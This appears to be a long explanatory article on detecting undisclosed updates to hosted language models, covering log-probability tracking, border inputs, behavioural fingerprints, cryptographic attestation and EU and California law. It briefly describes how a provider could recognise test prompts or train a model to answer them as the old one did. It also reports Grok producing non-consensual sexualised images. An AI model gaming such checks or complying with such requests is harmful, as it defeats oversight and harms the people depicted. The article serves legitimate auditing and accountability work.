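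Neither side doubted that the behaviour had changed. A programmer whose software relied on step-by-step answers would have had to rewrite the prompts, whether or not the model still had the ability. But the update was not silent, because OpenAI offered the March and June snapshots openly in its API. Chen and colleagues had therefore measured the difference between two generations in service at the same time.

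### Model Equality Testing

A change behind a single name is harder to detect, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical problem. The tester collects answers from the endpoint and from a reference, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a model's published weights, run on a trusted machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

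The main experiments used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The test compares pairs of answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It reports a difference if answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source. Its median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4% against known alterations such as quantization.

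In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

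The result suggests that different hosts were serving different versions of the "same" model, though a quantized copy or a wrong setting could explain a failed test equally well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) question the test's reliability. In their experiment with smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. They also measured large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, which they attributed to different inference software.

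### Log-probability tracking

A written answer reveals only which tokens the model chose. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These are natural logarithms, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69 and less likely tokens have more negative values. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a method called log-probability tracking:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, with log probabilities.
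2. Repeat this to collect a batch of responses, and collect a second batch later.
3. Work out each token's average log probability in each batch. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Calculate the average difference between the batches, S.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference that large.

The formula for S is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

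where $n$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two batches. The method needs averages because log probabilities fluctuate slightly from one identical request to the next.

In this invented example, only two tokens appear and each batch has three responses:

| Response | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first | −0.50 | −1.00 |
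| Monday, second | −0.52 | −0.97 |
| Monday, third | −0.48 | −1.03 |
| Tuesday, first | −0.60 | −0.86 |
| Tuesday, second | −0.62 | −0.83 |
| Tuesday, third | −0.58 | −0.89 |

Token A's average moves from −0.50 to −0.60, and token B's from −1.00 to −0.86. S is therefore (0.10 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.12.

For the permutation test, the tester ignores the dates, divides the six responses into two groups of three in every possible way, and calculates S for each division. Of the 20 divisions, only the original and the same one with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.12. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 5% threshold even though the batches do not overlap. With ten responses in each batch, there are 184,756 divisions, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. For batches that large, the tester would try a random selection of divisions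 instead of all of them.

One token in reply to "x" is enough because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the network, which slightly shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be missing to detect the change. Log-probability tracking was worse at detecting fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights, because this changes the model much less.

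At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing, and $332 with a set of 100 algebra questions. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it was costing $5 a day.

### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Because they followed some endpoints for longer than others, the table gives the combined observation time for each provider.

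| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Combined years of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
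| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

They set a high threshold for counting a change. Each hour they calculated S between two neighbouring windows of 24 responses, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the shift in the worked example would not have counted. The real number of changes may therefore be higher. A slow rollout could also go undetected, because each day's responses would differ only a little from the previous day's.

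OpenAI's zero is unlikely to be luck. At the overall rate, its endpoints would have had about six changes in 6.9 years of combined observation. If changes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is about 0.3%. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept these API models largely stable, but it does not apply to ChatGPT. DeepSeek's zero is very weak evidence, since it comes from one endpoint observed for about a month.

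One of Azure's two changes was at a GPT-4o endpoint, and one of Azure's automatic upgrades may have caused it. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API showed no change over the same months, from June to December 2025.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes. If the OpenAI, Azure and xAI endpoints all served closed models, they averaged about 0.3 suspected changes a year each, and the other endpoints about 1.1. Publishing a model's weights evidently does not ensure that each host's version stays the same.

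Some of the changes looked more serious than others. At Crusoe, a different token became the most likely reply from DeepSeek R1. At Chutes, the tokens in one model's replies changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about changes the team had detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

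### Border inputs

Log-probability tracking works only where the API returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, returned them. Chauvin and a partly different team then developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the answer. A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

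Before choosing a token, a model gives each one a score. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. If only tokens A and B are in contention, the probability of A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied, so that A and B each have a probability of 50%. A tiny update to the model then puts A ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises to 50.25%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.002 it rises to 99.3%, and a few answers are enough.

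Low temperature helps only if the scores start almost level. If A leads by 3 points before the update and 3.01 after it, the model answers A practically every time in both cases. Chauvin and colleagues prove this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens comes to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where $d$ measures how strongly the update moves the gap between the scores. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$ and the ratio falls to zero.

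Exact ties are common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues think this is because computers round the scores and the calculation varies slightly between requests. To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer.

They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are equally likely. To check for a change later, they send each prompt three more times. If the two tokens are still equally likely, each prompt will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will do so in only about one in 1,000 checks. When all five do, it is a strong sign that the tokens are no longer equally likely.

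Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input for 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. This rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included models that reason before answering. A border input for one model was 2.4 times as likely as other prompts to be one for the same model at another host, but hardly more likely to be one for a different model. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock in nearly 15,000 requests.

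Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change only if an endpoint's answers stayed near their original mix for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed by this measure. A fault as short as the three-day corruption of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 would not have counted.

One of the eight changes matches a public record. Together AI's changelog shows that on January 29 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these hosts may have made a similar switch, though this is only a guess because the changelog belongs to a different company.

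Eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and the higher rate is based on only eight changes. Hourly monitoring with border inputs would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

### Models that restrict both methods

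The most capable models can be harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model supports neither log probabilities nor custom temperatures. Testers therefore cannot track its log probabilities or set its temperature near zero, as they must for border inputs to be sensitive. Hidden reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Chauvin and colleagues could not see the first token that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models produced on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock does not show the models' reasoning.

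A provider can also make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, though not for those made through its own API.

Other methods compare ordinary text answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into lists of numbers and measures how much these differ from an earlier set. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model version, different inference software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

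Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test for relays, companies that resell access to other providers' models. The test prompts a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in the options they pick most often, even when the prompt asks for a random choice. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total for each of the four models they priced. They tried the method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

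The test can also estimate how often a second model answers under the advertised name. Suppose the advertised model picks "blue" 80% of the time and the substitute picks it 20% of the time. If the relay's answers are "blue" 68% of the time, the substitute's share $\pi$ follows from

$$0.68 = 0.80(1-\pi) + 0.20\pi$$

which gives $\pi = 0.2$, so the substitute answers one request in five. In principle, the same calculation could show how far a rollout had got. But the tester needs separate access to both models, which outsiders often lack when a provider is introducing a new checkpoint. The share also has to stay constant during the test, whereas in a rollout it grows. Miao and colleagues have tested these estimates only in simulations built from recorded answers.

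### What a detected change can mean

None of these methods alone can show whether a provider has replaced the weights or changed the software around them. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The change was real, but Parasail's explanation does not suggest a new generation of the model.

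Chauvin and colleagues could match only one of the 45 suspected changes in their two field studies directly to an announcement. Nobody knows how many of the others came from new weights, or how many changes the monitors missed.

Ordinary variation can also look like a series of changes. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra registered as a change, while Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable. Leshin and colleagues warn that a host may spread requests across different kinds of hardware, which makes it hard to tell a single change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. A half-finished rollout could produce similar variation between requests.

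A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and keep sending them to the old model. The one-letter prompt "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

Monitoring may also break a provider's rules. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the terms of nine model developers and found that six restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere forbids it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance.

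## Which version a safety test or a law refers to

Outside monitoring can show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but anyone relying on an earlier safety test also needs to know whether the system now answering is the one the testers examined. For ordinary software, engineers can usually find out. The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lists which versions of a program each security flaw affects, and a published version doesn't change. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that safety claims about hosted AI can't be tied to a fixed version in this way, because providers change the weights, prompts, filters and servers behind a name without changing the name.

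### Bound and unbound claims

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model refuses dangerous requests. Ristea and Mavroudis split this into two assertions: that the laboratory tested some configuration and it refused, and that people who use the same name later will reach that configuration. The test supports only the first. For the second, the name needs what they call referential stability:

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

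Here $i$ is the name, $c$ is one occasion when somebody uses it, and $r$ is the process that maps the name to a configuration. $C$ is the context, meaning all the times, places and users for which people want to rely on the claim. The name is stable if it leads to the same configuration, $s$, on every occasion in $C$.

A name can refer to a single model version in one context and to several in a wider one. "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" referred to the same weights for everyone on April 26, 2025, but not throughout that April. In Git, a branch name refers to the same commit only briefly, a tag does so by convention, and a commit hash always does. A safety claim about chat-latest is like a bug report that names only a branch, because the version it refers to can change.

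A claim is bound if the name is stable throughout the context and leads to some configuration. Otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the system the laboratory tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system and check the claim. Retiring a model has the same effect. After January 14, 2027, the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 will no longer work for ordinary API customers, so they will be unable to repeat any test of that model.

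Ristea and Mavroudis describe three problems. A researcher who fails to reproduce a published result cannot tell whether the result was wrong, the method differed or the model had changed. An auditor who examines a model before release cannot confirm that the company released that same version. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure cannot assume that tests on OpenAI's own service apply there.

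### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Developers can partly track changes to OpenAI's systems through system_fingerprint, a short code included in some API responses. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and it advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the requests in batches of 100 from one account in the United States, always with the same prompt, the same seed (a number that fixes the random choices) and a temperature of zero. Because they kept everything on their side constant, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

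| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have received alerts almost constantly. No fingerprint accounted for more than 10.2% of the study's responses from the August 2024 snapshot, so two of those responses picked at random would have had different fingerprints at least 89% of the time.

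The alias gpt-4o and the August snapshot shared 121 of the 145 fingerprints that appeared under either name. This fits OpenAI's statement that the alias points to that snapshot. The alias gpt-4.1 likewise shared 156 fingerprints with its snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared none with any other name.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that researchers in the field cannot tell a later reader which system a test examined, and the figures support this. They also write that the figures undermine the assumption that a pinned name gets a consistent serving configuration. That is true if "configuration" includes every server and software release, but it does not mean that the weights changed. If each fingerprint had stood for different weights, OpenAI would have served 145 versions of one 2024 checkpoint in 61 days. It is far more likely that OpenAI was running copies of the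 same checkpoint on many groups of machines and updating their software.

Under the study's definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to configurations that are "materially different", and whether a difference is material depends on the claim. A change in rounding can matter to a researcher who wants to reproduce one answer word for word, but it would probably make no difference to a refusal rate measured over thousands of prompts. The study counted fingerprints and did not compare the answers that came with them, so it cannot show how many of the differences were material.

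The best evidence on the models' answers suggests they were stable. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities and found no change at OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. This is compatible with the fingerprint study's result because the tracking method compares averages, so requests can move among slightly different servers without the method detecting a change, provided the mix of servers stays about the same. But the monitoring ended before the fingerprint study began, and it counted only large shifts. Neither study rules out a small change to the weights in spring 2026.

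OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it. The field had faults, but different snapshots had entirely separate sets of fingerprints, so a developer who collected enough of them could probably have noticed when an alias moved to another snapshot.

### The Grok image scandal

Ristea and Mavroudis use Grok as their main regulatory example. According to a Virginia state lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025. People soon used the tools to make sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Regulators in several countries intervened, and xAI changed the service several times in January.

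The changes did not reach every version of Grok at the same time. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that by January 9, users on X needed a paid subscription to make images, but the separate Grok app still let people make them for free. X announced further restrictions on January 14, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Virginia alleges that the app and website kept producing such images afterwards.

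Nine Reuters reporters tried to find out what had changed in Grok by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions. They often added that the person pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a new model, a new policy or chance, and xAI did not say what it had changed.

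Chance could reasonably explain the gap. If nothing had changed and the two batches were equally demanding, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, the reporters would have needed around 140 requests in each batch. Even then, they would have learned only that Grok's behaviour had changed, not whether xAI had retrained it or added a filter.

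Ristea and Mavroudis write that the audit trail was effectively broken because outsiders could not tell the version that made the images from the version meant to fix the problem. This fairly describes the difficulty of checking xAI's remedy, but X does not seem to have had Grok audited in the first place. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that the law required X to include it.

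The legal case also depends less on the model version than this example suggests. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of putting Grok's "functionalities" into its service and submitted a risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X could have failed in those duties whichever checkpoint was running. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

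For Virginia's claim, timing and configuration matter more. The state says X made misleading statements in January about its new safeguards, so a court may have to establish what the app and website did after those statements. The lawsuit quotes one part of the configuration, system prompt material that xAI had published, including an instruction to "assume good intent".

### When an update makes a new model under EU law

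Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the company also has to evaluate it and reduce the risks.

The Act does not define when an updated model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date a model from the start of its large pre-training run and treat it as the same model however the provider later changes it, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as merging and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

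Under this rule, the April 2025 update would not have created a new model, however much it changed GPT-4o's behaviour. (The duties did not yet apply that April.) If all the versions of GPT-4o came from one pre-training run, they were one model in the Commission's sense. The three lines of descent from the Olmo 3 base model also count as one model. Version numbers and product names make no difference, so two models that OpenAI sells under separate names would count as one if they shared a pre-training run. The Commission's "model" is therefore a family of checkpoints, several generations of which can be in service at the same time.

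A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

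If the original model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, an outside company would need to use more than $10^{25}$ to pass the threshold. Post-training with 1% of the original computing power would use $3 \times 10^{23}$, about 33 times less than the threshold. OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4o, but an outside company that made an update like April's would almost certainly have stayed below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning stays below it.

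Lawyers disagree on how to read the rule for original providers. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) calls "significant change" vague and advises both providers and downstream companies to consider whether their work has produced a new model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (Orrick, 2025) treats the original provider's later work as "never a new model" and applies the computing threshold only to others. The wording of the guidelines supports Orrick's reading, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

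The broad definition stops a provider from escaping its duties by calling each update minor. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, with fuller checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions". The guidelines do not specify whether releasing an update to hundreds of millions of people counts as such a decision. Old test results may also not hold for a new version of the same model. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o and the version it replaced were the same model under this definition, but OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic one because it behaved so differently.

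### Substantially modified models in California

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, ties its main disclosure duty to releases. The law covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

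The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is big enough to report. OpenAI would therefore apply its own criteria to an update like April's. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to publish any criteria.

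SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety framework, but not when they change a model. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the law when they write that it makes developers disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

It is unclear whether the law would have covered the April update. OpenAI has not said whether training GPT-4o took more than $10^{26}$ operations. If it did, OpenAI could have argued that a change of tone, better-timed memory and modest gains in science were not substantial. And if OpenAI had published a report, the law would not have required the report to mention sycophancy. The law requires basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50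 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

Small updates can have a legal effect, because SB 53 adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A model trained with $9.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be just under the $10^{26}$ threshold for a frontier model. If each update used $10^{24}$ operations, the third would bring the total to $1.01 \times 10^{26}$ and make it a frontier model, even if that update changed the model no more than the first two did.

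### Attestation by secure hardware

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to connect a test to the system it examined. One is cryptographic attestation, which depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps other software from reading or altering the program inside. It would work as follows:

1. The provider loads the weights and serving configuration into the protected area.
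2. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies exactly what the provider loaded, without revealing the weights.
3. The system signs each answer with a key tied to that report.
4. An auditor keeps the report from the day of the test, and a user later checks whether new answers carry a signature tied to the same one.

Like a commit hash, the report changes whenever the configuration does. During a rollout, the old and new checkpoints would have separate reports, and each user could see which checkpoint had produced their answer.

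To use this method, the provider has to run its models on suitable hardware, rebuild its serving software and manage the keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist. Users also have to trust the provider to set the system up honestly, because a company that controlled the whole chain of attestation could deceive them.

Attestation could also have the same problem as system_fingerprint. If the report covers everything, each software patch changes it, and an auditor sees hundreds of different reports for one checkpoint. A provider could avoid this by attesting to the weights separately from the serving software. The auditor would then know whether the weights had changed, but would still have to judge whether other changes mattered.

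Mathematical proofs could replace some of this trust in hardware. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without disclosing the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that one system for this, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Another method, TOPLOC, needs less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation.

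### Behavioural fingerprints

The other proposal requires only ordinary access to the model. It compares the model's new responses with a stored record of earlier ones, as the methods for monitoring endpoints do. A match establishes only a probability that the system is the same.

Telling two versions of one model apart is harder than telling different models apart. The LLMmap method can distinguish 42 language model versions with over 95% accuracy using only eight prompts. But Ristea and Mavroudis warn that methods built to recognise a model may average away the small differences that would reveal an update. A more sensitive test may instead mistake normal variation between OpenAI's many backends for a new version.

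A provider that recognised the prompts could also train a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and changing them over time. If the answers to the secret prompts changed but the answers to the public ones did not, the provider might have adapted to the test. The testers would also have to spread their requests over different accounts and locations to look like ordinary users.

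For these reasons they recommend attestation when a regulator has to rule out deliberate concealment, and behavioural fingerprints for researchers checking whether a failed replication used a changed model. Both methods require someone to make a record while the version is still running. Nobody can now fingerprint the version of Grok that was running in December 2025 unless xAI has kept that configuration and lets outsiders use it.

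## Discrete or overlapping generations: the comparison with population biology

Nobody would need to record which version had answered if providers always replaced one generation completely before starting the next. Population geneticists' standard model of that kind of replacement is the Wright–Fisher model. In another standard model, the Moran model, one individual dies at a time and a new one replaces it.

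### The Wright–Fisher and Moran models

Both models describe a population of constant size $N$ with individuals of two types, A and B, as Czuppon and Traulsen (2021) explain in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*. In the Wright–Fisher model, a whole new population takes over at each step. Each new individual picks a parent at random from the previous generation and inherits its type. If $k$ of the parents are type A, the chance of picking one of them is

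$$p_k = \frac{(1+s)k}{(1+s)k + N - k}$$

where $s$ is type A's advantage in reproducing. With no advantage, $s$ is zero and the chance is simply $k/N$.

In the Moran model, one individual reproduces at each step and its offspring replaces one of the others, so the number of type A individuals changes by one at most. The chance that it rises is

$$T_k^+ = p_k\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

Suppose a service runs ten copies of a model, five from an old checkpoint and five from a new one, and neither checkpoint has an advantage. After one Wright–Fisher step, anywhere from zero to ten copies could be from the new checkpoint. The chance of exactly five is 25%, and the chance of all ten is about one in 1,000. After one Moran step, there is a 28% chance of six copies from the new checkpoint, a 28% chance of four and a 44% chance that the number is still five.

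Geneticists often choose between the models for convenience, because the Moran model is easier to solve exactly. The two can lead to the same results. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* compares them on the build-up of harmful mutations in an asexual population and finds that overlap makes no difference. But overlap matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know which checkpoint answered on a particular day.

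### Which model fits a deployed service

A rollout looks most like the Moran model. The provider has a limited number of chips and switches them to the new checkpoint a few at a time, so the total stays roughly constant while the mix of checkpoints changes. With the loading software that Zhu and colleagues built, a new replica has a parent of sorts, because it copies its weights from a running replica. The Wright–Fisher model is closer to what DeepSeek's API customers see when the company points a model name at a new version.

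Neither model describes OpenAI's API well. In the Moran model any individual may be the next to die, whatever its age, so an old type dwindles at random. OpenAI instead closes public access to a snapshot on a date it announced months earlier. Its snapshots are more like annual crops sown in one field at different times, because each crop dies all at once but the crops' lives overlap.

In both models, chance also determines the outcome. If the new type has no advantage, its share is as likely to fall as to rise. In a rollout, the provider raises the new version's share on purpose, and chance may decide only which users get it first. An A/B test is a little closer to natural selection, but the company's staff choose the winner from the results, as a plant breeder would.

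In the basic form of both population models, a type that has disappeared cannot come back. But OpenAI's rollback of April 2025 returned the earlier GPT-4o to all ordinary ChatGPT users after about three days in which none of them had it. Even a provider that switches every server at once can bring back an old generation if it has saved the checkpoint. A saved checkpoint works like the dormant seeds that led Allendorf and Ryman to doubt whether even annual plants have separate generations.

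### Bottlenecks

In *Individuals*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks how to tell reproduction from growth. In a grove of quaking aspen, hundreds of apparent trees may grow from one root system, and it is unclear whether the first tree has had offspring or just grown larger. One way to decide is to look for a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell. Whatever grows from that cell counts as a new individual, even if it has the same genes as its parent. Aspen shoots pass through a partial bottleneck, since each begins from a small piece of root rather than a single cell.

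Bottlenecks matter for evolution because growth has to start over, so a small mutation in the first cell can affect the whole organism. *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations* models cells in separate patches. When a single cell founds each patch, cells compete less within the patch, and new patches inherit more reliably from old ones. Wider bottlenecks slow evolution.

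A model release goes through a very narrow bottleneck, because every replica comes from one saved checkpoint. Whatever training has done to that checkpoint reaches every user who gets the release. For this reason, one round of training made GPT-4o flatter people all over the world in April 2025, and OpenAI could remove the fault by withdrawing one version. If the copy on each server had kept learning from its own users, some copies might have become sycophantic and others not, and OpenAI would have had to examine them separately.

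Unaltered replicas of a checkpoint have identical weights, which makes them more alike than the cells of a body. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) estimates that a human cell division introduces an average of about 1.8 point mutations. Two cells whose last common ancestor was 40 divisions ago would differ at about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 places in their DNA.

Coexistence doesn't weaken the bottleneck, because the bottleneck concerns how a generation begins. A mother and daughter each started as one cell, even if they are alive together for 50 years. Likewise, copies of each 2024 GPT-4o snapshot did not become less uniform when GPT-5 arrived. A provider would weaken the bottleneck if it released several slightly different checkpoints as one version, or let each copy keep changing after launch. Merging before release, as with A.X K2, does not weaken it, because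 the developer still copies one finished checkpoint.

The comparison applies better to the whole set of replicas than to a single one. Godfrey-Smith applies the idea of a bottleneck to collectives, whose parts can reproduce, and thinks it is of little use for "scaffolded reproducers" such as viruses, which depend on outside machinery. A replica depends entirely on such machinery, because servers and loading software copy it.

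He looks for two other marks of reproduction in a collective. The first is a division between cells that can found a new organism and cells that cannot. AI models usually have a similar division, because the running copies answer requests while a separate training process produces the next version. The second mark is integration, and replicas have little of it. Each can do its job without the rest, so they are more like a school of fish than a bee colony.

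### The number of versions in service

The average number of checkpoints in service at once follows from how often a provider releases them and how long each lasts:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the release rate and $W$ is the average service life. A provider that releases a checkpoint every two months and serves each for 14 months has 0.5 × 14 = 7 checkpoints in service. The formula, which engineers call Little's law, holds for any mix of long and short lives, as long as the release rate and the average life stay steady.

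If the answer is one, the provider can run discrete generations, retiring each version when the next arrives. For example, a company could release a model every two months and redirect each model's users to its successor two months after release. Google came close to this with some Gemini models in 2026.

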